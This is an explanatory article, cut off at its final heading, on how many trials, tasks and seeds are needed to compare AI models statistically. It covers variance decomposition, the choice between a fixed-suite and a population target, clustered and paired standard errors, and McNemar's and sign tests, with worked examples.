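# How many trials, tasks and seeds are needed to compare AI models

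## Cells, trials, seeds and the two sources of noise

In an AI evaluation, a model attempts a set of problems and a grader scores each attempt. Companies use the scores to decide which model to release or buy, and researchers use them to judge whether a change in training helped. Most of these decisions rest on a difference between two scores, and chance affects both. A model can score 63% one day and 61% the next on the same problems, and it would probably score differently again on new problems of the same kind. The number of problems and repeats an evaluator needs depends on how much scores vary between repeats and between sets of problems.

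Until recently, most papers gave one score per model and set the highest in bold, often without testing whether the lead was due to chance. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its model family, was an exception. Many of its tables give a 95% confidence interval (roughly, a margin for chance) for each model's score, but not for the difference between two models. In November 2024, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gave formulas for the uncertainty of a single score, the uncertainty of a difference between scores, and the number of questions an evaluation needs. The paper draws heavily on older work on experiment design. Habits have changed slowly, and Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers who test AI agents still run each task only once.

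### A running example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new generation of a model beats the old one. The evaluator has a suite of 12 *tasks*, each a single question, problem or scenario. Both models attempt every task under two *conditions*, or experimental settings, such as with and without web search. A *cell* is one model on one task under one condition, so there are 2 × 12 × 2 = 48 cells. A *trial* is one complete run that yields one score, and the evaluator runs 10 trials in each cell, for a total of 480.

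All the trials in a cell must share the same settings, including the prompt and the *harness*, which is the software, tools, limits and scoring rules through which a model attempts the tasks. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides this into an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, and an agent harness, which lets the model act.) Even limits that seem minor can change results substantially. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes experiments that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks, and changed only the computing resources that each run could use. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than with strict enforcement of the suite's recommended limits. Two runs with different memory limits therefore belong to different cells, even if everything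 else matches.

A *seed* is a number that fixes one source of randomness, such as the sampling of words, the layout of a generated environment or the training of the model. Seeds and trials are easy to confuse because evaluators often give each trial its own seed. But every source of randomness can affect a trial, including those its seed doesn't fix.

The example also needs two variances. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. For a pass-or-fail score with success probability p, it equals p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5 and is zero when the result is certain. The example assumes that each model has a *within-cell variance*, the variance between trials of the same cell, of 0.15. This is about the variance of a model that passes a task 82% or 18% of the time. The example also assumes that the true difference between the two models varies from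 task to task with a variance of 0.02. The square root of 0.02 is about 0.14, or 14 points, so if the new model leads by 10 points on average, it would not be unusual for it to lead by 24 points on one task and trail by 4 on another.

### Why a second run gives a different score

Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

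Repeated runs at temperature 0 often give different answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues sent the same question about Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause was variation in how busy the server was, which changes how many requests it processes in each batch. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the team switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

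With agents, which work through many steps and use tools, such small differences grow. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperature settings each, and ran every combination ten times. The best and worst scores among ten runs with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0, one model's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then followed different strategies. Some of the variation does not come from the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, retries and time-outs among the causes.

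These measurements also give a rough check on the hypothetical 0.15. Across the twelve combinations, the standard deviation of the overall score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points (0.007 to 0.018 as a proportion). If trials of different tasks are independent, squaring those proportions and multiplying by the 500 tasks gives an average within-cell variance of between 0.02 and 0.16. So 0.15 is realistic, but towards the noisy end of that range.

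The average hides large differences between tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration five times on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 gave mixed results, yet the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Five matching results do not prove that a cell has no variance, because a model with a 90% chance of success on each run passes all five runs 59% of the time.

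### Why another set of tasks would also give a different score

Even if a model answered every question the same way every time, its score would still depend on which questions the evaluator picked. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If A gets half of all the questions the evaluator could have picked right, its number of correct answers on a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5. A two-question lead is well within the variation between equally good sets of questions, and repeating the test on the original 100 would never reveal that variation.

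This approach treats a suite as a sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. Miller states this assumption explicitly. The population is hypothetical, since nobody has a list of all the coding problems that might have gone into a benchmark. The assumption is reasonable when the evaluator cares about a general skill. It makes less sense when the evaluator cares only about the particular tasks, as with a published driving-theory test. In that case, only the variation between trials matters.

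### The law of total variance

One identity connects the two effects. Write x for the score that a model would average on a task over endless trials, and s for the score it gets on a single trial. Across tasks drawn at random and trials run at random,

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[Var(s | task)]

or, in words, **total variance = between-task variance + mean within-cell variance**. *Between-task variance* measures how much the expected score differs from one task to the next. The second term is the within-cell variance averaged over tasks. Different authors use different names for the same quantities: Wang calls them data variance and prediction variance, and Miller speaks of the variance of the conditional mean and the mean conditional variance.

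Miller applies the identity to a simple case where each score is 0 or 1 and the success probability x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks.

- The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3. The between-task variance is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.
- A task with success probability x has a within-cell variance of x(1 − x), whose average is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.
- The total is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, the variance of a fair coin, as it should be when the average score is one half.

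Two thirds of the variance in this case lies within cells. Averaging K trials per task shrinks the within-cell part to 1/(6K) but leaves the between-task part at 1/12. The total variance is then (1 + 2/K)/3 times its single-trial value.

| Trials per task (K) | Variance of a task's average score | Share of the one-trial variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.167 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 50% |
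| 6 | 0.111 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 0.083 | 33% |

The second trial removes a third of the variance. Going from six trials to ten removes only about 4% of the original variance, and no number of trials can remove more than two thirds. Adding tasks reduces both parts of the variance, because the variance of the overall score is the figure in the middle column divided by the number of tasks.

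The two-thirds limit is specific to this spread of difficulty. If the model had a 50% chance of passing every task, all the variance would lie within cells, and repetition could remove nearly all of it. Repetition would not reduce the variance at all if the model always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. Some researchers summarise how the variance is divided with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between cells. A high value may only mean that the tasks differ widely in difficulty, so *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) subtracts each task's average before pooling tasks.

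Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to eliminate within-cell variance, and the uniform case shows why. If the model answers true-or-false questions in one token, then at temperature 0 it always gets right the questions on which it had better than even odds, and always gets the others wrong. The within-cell variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is unchanged, but extra trials can no longer reduce any of it. Wang found a similar shift in real data on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Between-task variance dominated at temperature 0.2 and within-cell variance at 0.8, with about the same total. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, in which case the evaluator is measuring something else.

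### Standard error, interval, p-value and power

The *standard error* of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have across many repeats of the whole evaluation. In the running example, the average of one cell's ten trials has a standard error on that task of √(0.15/10), or about 12 points. For a suite of n pass-or-fail tasks with one trial each, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/n).

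*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* applied that formula to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Llama 3 405B scored 89.0%, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points. A *95% confidence interval* comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. With plenty of tasks, the usual method is to go 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here 4.8 points, for a range of 84.2% to 93.8%. (With only 12 tasks, 1.96 is too small a multiplier.)

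Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.0% on the same problems, and the Llama report set that figure in bold. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 3.2 points. The 3-point lead is therefore 0.93 standard errors. The *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good, is about 0.35. On this analysis, chance could easily have produced the lead. A *paired comparison*, which compares the models problem by problem, would usually give a smaller standard error.

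Most researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. In Anthropic's memory experiment, the success rate did not differ significantly between the recommended limits and three times those limits (p = 0.40), but the 6-point gain with no cap was significant (p < 0.01). A *false positive* is a significant result when no true difference exists. An evaluator who uses the 0.05 threshold should expect about 5 false positives in every 100 comparisons between equally good models.

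*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. If Claude's true lead on problems like HumanEval's were 3 points, an unpaired test with 164 problems would find it significant only about 15% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which with this standard error would require a true lead of about 9 points, the design's *minimum detectable difference*. A non-significant result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal.

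Precision improves slowly as the number of scores grows. When an evaluator adds up n independent scores, the chance errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum grows in proportion to √n rather than n. Dividing the sum by n gives an average whose standard error is proportional to 1/√n. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks, 2.5 with 400, and 1 with 2,500.

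The rule holds for independent scores, but evaluation scores are often correlated. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Repeated trials of one task are correlated in the same way. Suppose difficulty in the running example were uniformly distributed across tasks. For one model under one condition, the evaluator has 120 runs on 12 tasks, and the correct standard error is √(0.100/12), or 9.1 points. Treating the 120 runs as 120 tasks would give 4.6 points, half the correct figure.

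## Choosing what the result should generalise to

For one model on 12 tasks, a standard error of 9.1 points is right only if the evaluator wants to generalise to tasks beyond those 12. If only those 12 matter, all the error comes from trial noise, and the same uniform spread of difficulty gives a standard error of √((1/6)/120), or 3.7 points. The score is the same either way, but an evaluator should decide early whether the conclusion will be "the new model does better on these tasks" or "the new model does better on tasks like these".

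### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) was published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026 as report AI 800-3. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The average score over the questions can estimate both, but they need different confidence intervals. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as chance error.

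The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version for pass-or-fail scores sets

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The regression estimates a separate ability for each model, but treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution and estimates how widely they spread. (It also pulls extreme difficulty estimates towards the average, which is a form of partial pooling.) Averaging p over the whole distribution of difficulties, and not just over the questions in the benchmark, gives an estimate of generalized accuracy.

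Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows the GPQA-Diamond results, in which all the methods gave similar accuracies. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of questions like it. The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but this precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, and the report claims it only when the mixed model fits the data well.

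The regression also separates variance between questions from variance between trials of the same question. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On the penguin questions, their success varied more from question to question but less from one trial to the next. With equal numbers of questions and trials, a confidence interval that treats the questions as fixed would be wider for Formal Fallacies, because it reflects only the variation between trials.

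### The running example under each target

In one condition of the running example, the evaluator averages ten trials of each model on each of the 12 tasks and subtracts one average from the other. Each average has a variance of 0.15/10, or 0.015, so trial noise gives the difference on each task a variance of 0.030.

- **For these 12 tasks only**, the variance of the average difference is 0.030/12, which is the same as 0.30/120. The standard error is √0.0025, or **0.050**.
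- **For the wider population**, the true difference also varies from task to task with a variance of 0.02. The variance of the average difference is (0.02 + 0.030)/12, or 0.05/12, and the standard error is **0.065**.

Suppose the new model leads by 12 points. If the tasks are treated as fixed, the lead is 2.4 standard errors, which is significant. If they are treated as a sample from a larger population of tasks, the lead is only 1.9 standard errors, below the 1.96 required for significance even with a large suite. The evaluator could report that the new model beat the old one on this suite, but could not yet conclude that it is better at this kind of work.

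The standard error for the population of tasks is easier to compute from real data. The evaluator divides the standard deviation of the 12 task differences by √12. Those differences already include trial noise, so the evaluator doesn't need to separate the two variances. The standard error for the fixed set of tasks requires an estimate of the within-cell variance, which takes at least two trials per cell. An evaluator who runs each task once can therefore calculate an interval for the population but not for the suite.

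### Why repeated trials are not extra tasks

Pooling all the runs as if each were a separate task gives the wrong standard error for both targets. If B is the between-task variance, W the mean within-cell variance, n the number of tasks and K the number of trials per task, pooling gives a variance of (B + W)/(nK). The correct variance is W/(nK) for the fixed tasks and B/n + W/(nK) for the population. Pooling therefore overstates the variance for the fixed tasks, because it includes differences between tasks, and understates it for the population, because it divides B by K as well as by n.

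For the difference between the two models in the running example, B is 0.02 and W is 0.30 (0.15 from each model). The standard errors are:

| Trials per cell | These 12 tasks | Wider population | Runs counted as tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.041 | 0 |

The pooled figure is 20% too small for the population at ten trials, and at 100 trials it is little more than a third of the correct value. An evaluator who pools can make any difference between two models significant by running the same 12 tasks often enough, unless the models' averages on those tasks are exactly equal.

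The error is usually larger for a single model's score, because tasks differ more in difficulty than in how far one model leads another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After 20 runs of each task, the average score was 0.48. The standard error was 0.073 with runs grouped by task and 0.025 with all 400 runs pooled. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) was therefore 0.34 to 0.63 when grouped and 0.43 to 0.53 when pooled. Variation between runs of the same task alone contributed 0.020, so the pooled standard error was somewhat too large for a conclusion about only these 20 tasks.

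Both errors also occur in real data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems. For the typical model, the interval from pooling all 495 runs was 2.05 times too narrow for conclusions about new problems and 1.96 times too wide for conclusions about the same 99. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so later runs mostly repeated the first result. With intervals that kept the runs grouped by problem, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

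The *design effect*, 1 + (K − 1)ρ, gives a quick estimate of the factor by which pooling understates the variance for the population. K is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the intraclass correlation (here, the share of the variance that lies between tasks). Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744, which gives a design effect of 3.98 with five runs. Its square root, 1.99, is close to the 2.05 they measured.

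*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers reruns at temperature 0. If a model gives identical answers to 30 questions in each of ten runs, pooling the runs produces 300 observations and a standard error about √10 times smaller, but adds no information. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an example in which the standard error is too large. A model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest. Its score is 50% on every repeat, so the correct standard error for that benchmark is zero, but the usual formula gives a positive one.

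Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites their work on it to justify analysing results by item.

### Tasks that come in related groups

Different tasks can also be related, such as DROP questions about the same passage or coding tasks from the same repository. If a new sample would include new passages, the passages are the independent draws, not the questions.

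*Clustered standard errors* handle this by working with groups. Miller gives a formula that is equivalent, apart from a negligible correction, to

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of [ Σ within the group of (s − s̄) ]² )

where s is a question's score, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of questions. The evaluator adds up the deviations within each group before squaring. If a model does well on every question about one passage and badly on every question about another, the deviations within each group reinforce one another and the standard error rises. If scores within a passage are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. To compare two models, the evaluator replaces each score with the difference between the models' scores on that question.

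Miller measured the effect by testing Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the number of independent questions that would produce an equally precise estimate.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
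| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in 10 languages | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its results are only as precise as those from far fewer questions. This is partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has about three.

Templates can have an even stronger effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details such as names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of one model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals covered the true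 score only 51% of the time. The intraclass correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the design effect those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants per template, with the same number of templates, would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Repositories matter less than templates. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that a median of only 3.4% of the variance in results lay between repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, because so many tasks came from each repository.

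How to group results depends on what would change in a new sample. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals had 58% coverage when each simulated test took all its problems from 12 of those combinations, and 99% when every test kept the same mix. Subjects are therefore not clusters if any new version of the suite would include the same subjects in the same proportions. A paraphrase rarely counts as a new task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a question, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. In one of its measurements, counting each row separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

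None of this affects the standard error for a fixed suite, as long as the trials are independent. Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are only a few groups.

### When each target is right

The fixed target is right when the claim is only about the tasks tested. Ye's examples include reporting performance on a published benchmark and auditing an item bank. A company might also need to know only whether a new model can handle 12 specific workflows before release. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) describes a case from medicine and software engineering, where researchers use language models to pick relevant papers for a systematic review. If the researchers already have the correct label for every abstract in a review, they have the complete population for that review, and they need to state which wider population any reported interval covers.

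Ye also lists comparing two models on the same problems as a use of the fixed target. That is right if the conclusion is only about those problems, but often it is broader. A company that picks a model because it scored higher on a coding suite will use it on other code, and a researcher who says a training method improves reasoning means reasoning in general. Both need the population figure. Ye makes a similar point about research questions such as whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

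Running a random subset of a larger fixed suite falls between these two cases. The unused tasks add uncertainty, but their number is limited. Survey statisticians therefore multiply the between-task part of the variance by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of tasks run and N is the number in the full suite. If the 12 tasks in the running example were a random half of a suite of 24, the variance would be (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.030)/12 and the standard error 0.058, between the other two figures. Qiu found that without this correction, predictions of how much the standard deviation would increase when a test was concentrated on fewer sources were off by 13% to 35%.

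### Suites that are not random samples

One objection to the population target is that hardly anyone draws benchmark tasks at random. Authors choose tasks that are interesting, easy to grade or hard for current models. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 most recent free LeetCode problems (one later dropped out) and acknowledge that this is a census of one period, not a random sample. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its writing tasks as representative of a larger universe, although it has only two of each type.

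The objection is correct, and no formula removes it. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot fix an unrepresentative mix of tasks. But falling back on the fixed target helps only if readers stop generalising to other tasks. If they will still take the result as evidence about other tasks, an interval that leaves out task variation will mislead them more than one that includes it.

For a hand-picked suite, the population standard error still estimates how much the result would change if someone used a similar process to assemble another suite whose tasks varied as much as these do. It doesn't account for bias in that process. If the suite leaves out long tasks and the new model is worse at them, the interval will be centred in the wrong place, however wide it is. The interval can also be too wide if the evaluator deliberately balanced the suite. When Qiu spread 40 SWE-bench tasks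 evenly over eight repositories, the score varied slightly less than with 40 random tasks.

Some evaluators can make the assumption true. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) recommends naming the process that generates the tasks, and declaring in advance whether a list of tasks is the target itself or a sample. A company could draw tasks at random from last month's customer requests, and a researcher could generate them with a program. The result then generalises to whatever the process produces, which may be narrower than it sounds. For example, random GSM-Symbolic variants are a fair sample of variants, but their templates all come from 100 original problems. Where no such process exists, it is sensible to report both intervals, as Zhou and colleagues do. This needs no extra data once the evaluator has repeated trials, and declaring the main target beforehand prevents a later switch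 to whichever interval makes the result look better.

The evaluator must also decide whether to generalise across conditions. If the two conditions in the running example are with and without web search, they are the only two of interest and the evaluator can treat them as fixed. If they are two of many possible prompt wordings, the evaluator may want to generalise to other wordings, and two are far too few to show how much wording matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tried to generalise in this way from four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model). It estimated how reliably a model would keep its position if both changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

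## Running two model generations on the same tasks

The standard errors for the running example, 5.0 points for the 12 tasks alone and 6.5 for the wider population, assume that both models attempted the same tasks. If each model had its own random set of 12, one set might be easier, and part of any gap between the models would be due to chance. Wang compares this to students taking different exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The 10-point gap would be stronger evidence of a difference in ability if both had taken the same paper.

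### The variance of a paired difference

Let A and B be the scores of the two models on a task drawn at random, and let a and b be the amounts by which they differ from each model's average. Since (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, averaging over tasks and trials gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive if the models tend to do well on the same tasks, and zero if they attempt separate random sets of tasks. Dividing Var(A − B) by the number of tasks gives the variance of the average difference.

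Only shared difficulty contributes to the covariance, because luck in one model's run is independent of luck in the other's (unless their trials share environment seeds, which a later section covers). Pairing therefore cancels differences in difficulty that affect both models, but does not reduce the within-cell variance.

Miller works through a case in which two models' expected scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model has a between-task variance of 1/12, so the covariance is half of that, 1/24. With no trial noise, the unpaired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, and the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. Pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of tasks. (Miller gives the saving as one third, but that is an arithmetic slip.)

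Pass-or-fail scores also have trial noise, which in this case adds 1/6 per trial for each model. The saving then depends on the number of trials:

| Trials per task | Unpaired variance | Paired variance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 42% |
| Unlimited | 0.167 | 0.083 | 50% |

With one trial per task, the correlation between the two models' raw scores would be only 0.17, even though the correlation between task difficulty for one model and for the other is 0.5. A low correlation in single-trial data is therefore not a reason to give up on pairing.

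In the running example, the true difference between the models has a variance of 0.02 across tasks. If each model's expected scores have a between-task variance of 1/12, the correlation between the two models' expected scores is 0.88, which is high but plausible for two generations of one model. With ten trials per cell, testing the models on separate sets of tasks would give a standard error of 12.8 points, about twice the 6.5 points from shared tasks. The evaluator would need about 47 separate tasks per model to match the precision of 12 shared tasks.

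### Which noise remains after pairing

In a study first published in December 2025 and since revised, Wang measured how much pairing helps for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang estimated the variance of the paired difference for each pair on each benchmark. Where models had answered the same task more than once, Wang split this variance into a part from differences among each model's answers to the same task and a part from differences between tasks. The main plots leave out pairs whose scores are more than five standard errors apart, because the better model is obvious in those cases.

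With one answer per question, the total variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. This is the variance of a single model's score, and half of what two independent scores would give. Wang explains this by assuming that both models have the same chance of success on any given question, and that these chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts many questions near 0 or 1. Half of each model's variance then comes from differences between questions, and half from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Pairing cancels the first half for both models, and the remaining halves add up to p(1 − p).

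After pairing, most of the remaining noise was within-cell. On MATH500, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the between-task standard error was typically less than half the within-cell one. The gap was larger in an example on the project's website for training runs on SWE-bench Verified, with data from 150 models. The standard error of one model's score was 2.2 points, and variation between tasks alone would have produced 1.8. Wang puts the standard error of the paired difference at 1.9 points, and variation between tasks alone would have produced only 0.22. Pairing therefore reduced the between-task share of the variance from about two thirds to about 1%.

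The likely reason is that developers train language models on similar data with similar methods, so models of similar overall ability find the same questions hard. The difference in their expected scores therefore barely changes from question to question, while trial noise from both models adds to the variance of the measured difference. The running example fits this pattern. Its between-task variance is 0.02, and its within-cell variance is 0.30 with a single trial of each model. Reducing the within-cell variance to 0.02 takes 15 trials per cell.

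Pairing and repeated trials therefore work best together. Wang illustrates this with the 164 problems of HumanEval, for two models that each solve about half:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many trials | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial | 4 points | 8 points |
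| Paired, averaged over many trials | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The Beta model explains most of the numbers in this table. The unpaired variance per problem is 0.5, half from differences in difficulty and half from trial noise. Averaging over trials removes the trial noise and pairing removes the variance from difficulty, so either alone reduces the standard error by only a factor of √2. Together they would reduce it to zero if exactly the same problems were hard for both models. The remaining standard error of 1 to 2 points comes from real differences in which problems are hard for each model. Reaching the same precision without either technique would take roughly 8 to 30 times as many problems.

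A second example compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model). On SWE-bench Verified, run B scored above run A throughout training. Wang tested this lead with the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks many times, with replacement, and counts how often the result reverses. When the analysis ignored the pairing of the two runs' results on each task, A led in many of the redrawn sets. With pairing and one answer per task, B's lead was 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.09). Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005). If all the noise came from variation between a run's answers to the same task, averaging five results would have multiplied the 1.7 by √5, giving 3.8. The observed 3.5 is close to that, so very little of the noise can have come from the choice of tasks. However, the averaged result describes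 a stretch of training rather than a single finished model.

Two generations may differ more than two checkpoints do. A new model that has learned to use a tool might do much better on some tasks and no better on others, which would increase the between-task variance. Wang also reports that when models do little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests, the noise is closer to what independent scores would produce. The data come only from tests of correctness, and the analysis does not adjust for related tasks, such as tasks from the same repository.

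An evaluator can measure the split by running a few trials per cell and subtracting the trial noise from the variance of the task-by-task differences (0.05 − 0.030 = 0.02 in the running example). The subtraction matters most when K is small. Wang found that, with five answers per question on MATH500, estimates made without it were off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Averaging over trials also determines what the comparison measures. Suppose the old model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the new one has 90%. The new model is clearly better if users take one answer, but both could approach 100% if users take the most common of many answers. The ranking can reverse in another of Wang's examples, where model A has a 10% chance on every question, while B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. B has the higher average, but with enough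 attempts and a reliable way to check answers, A solves everything while B still solves half.

### McNemar's test and the sign test

Many evaluators run each task once and have only a pass or a fail for each model. The results then fit in a two-by-two table. Suppose the first trial of each task in one condition of the running example gave:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 5 | 1 |
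| **Old model fails** | 4 | 2 |

The new model passes nine of the 12 tasks and the old one six, a lead of 25 points. The models agree on seven tasks, so *McNemar's test* uses only the other five, of which the new model passes four and the old one passes one. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4–1, in either direction, would then be 2 × (5 + 1)/32, or 0.375, so the 25-point lead could easily be due to chance. Even a 5–0 split would give p = 0.0625, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six disagreements.

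The test is much more useful with more tasks. Suppose that out of 500 tasks, both models pass 300, both fail 110, the new model alone passes 55, and the old model alone passes 35. The new model scores 71% and the old model 67%. When the two counts of disagreements are large, their difference divided by the square root of their sum is approximately the number of standard errors between the scores, here 20/√90, or 2.1. The exact p-value is about 0.045. An unpaired test on the same totals gives p = 0.17 because it doesn't account for how often the models agreed.

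Pairing helps more as the models become more alike. *When LLMs get significantly worse* covers compressed models, which typically disagree with the original on about 10% of questions. At an accuracy of about 50%, treating the scores as independent would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In one case, compression lowered a small Llama model's accuracy by only 0.79 points over several benchmarks, but the paired test gave p = 0.00002. That test was one-sided because it was meant to detect only a loss of accuracy. A two-sided test is usually better for comparing generations, because the new model could be worse.

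*DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports more ordinary differences. On 268 shared questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 10.6% (p < 0.001). Gemini Flash scored 18.4%, which was not significantly different from Opus (p = 0.243). *DRBENCHER* ran each question three times and used the majority result for the test. This reduces noise, but it measures how often a model succeeds in at least two of three runs rather than its average success rate.

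Disagreements alone are not evidence that two models differ, because two runs of the same model can also disagree. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest in which Claude Opus 5 was given the same 18 flawed items twice and should have rejected them all both times. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdicts differed on seven items (39%), purely because of noise between repeated runs on the same item. Given those totals, the seven mismatches must have split 4–3, for which McNemar's test gives p = 1.

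McNemar's test does not suit ten trials per cell, because pairing up the trials and counting 120 results per condition would treat repeats as extra tasks. The evaluator can instead use the paired standard error or the *sign test*, which counts the tasks on which each model has the higher average. McNemar's exact test is the same calculation with one binary result per task. If the new model has the higher average on 10 of the 12 tasks and the old model on 2, p is 0.039, while a 9–3 split gives 0.15. The sign test is simple and makes few assumptions, but it ignores the size of each difference, so it often misses improvements that the paired standard error would detect.

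### What breaks the pairing

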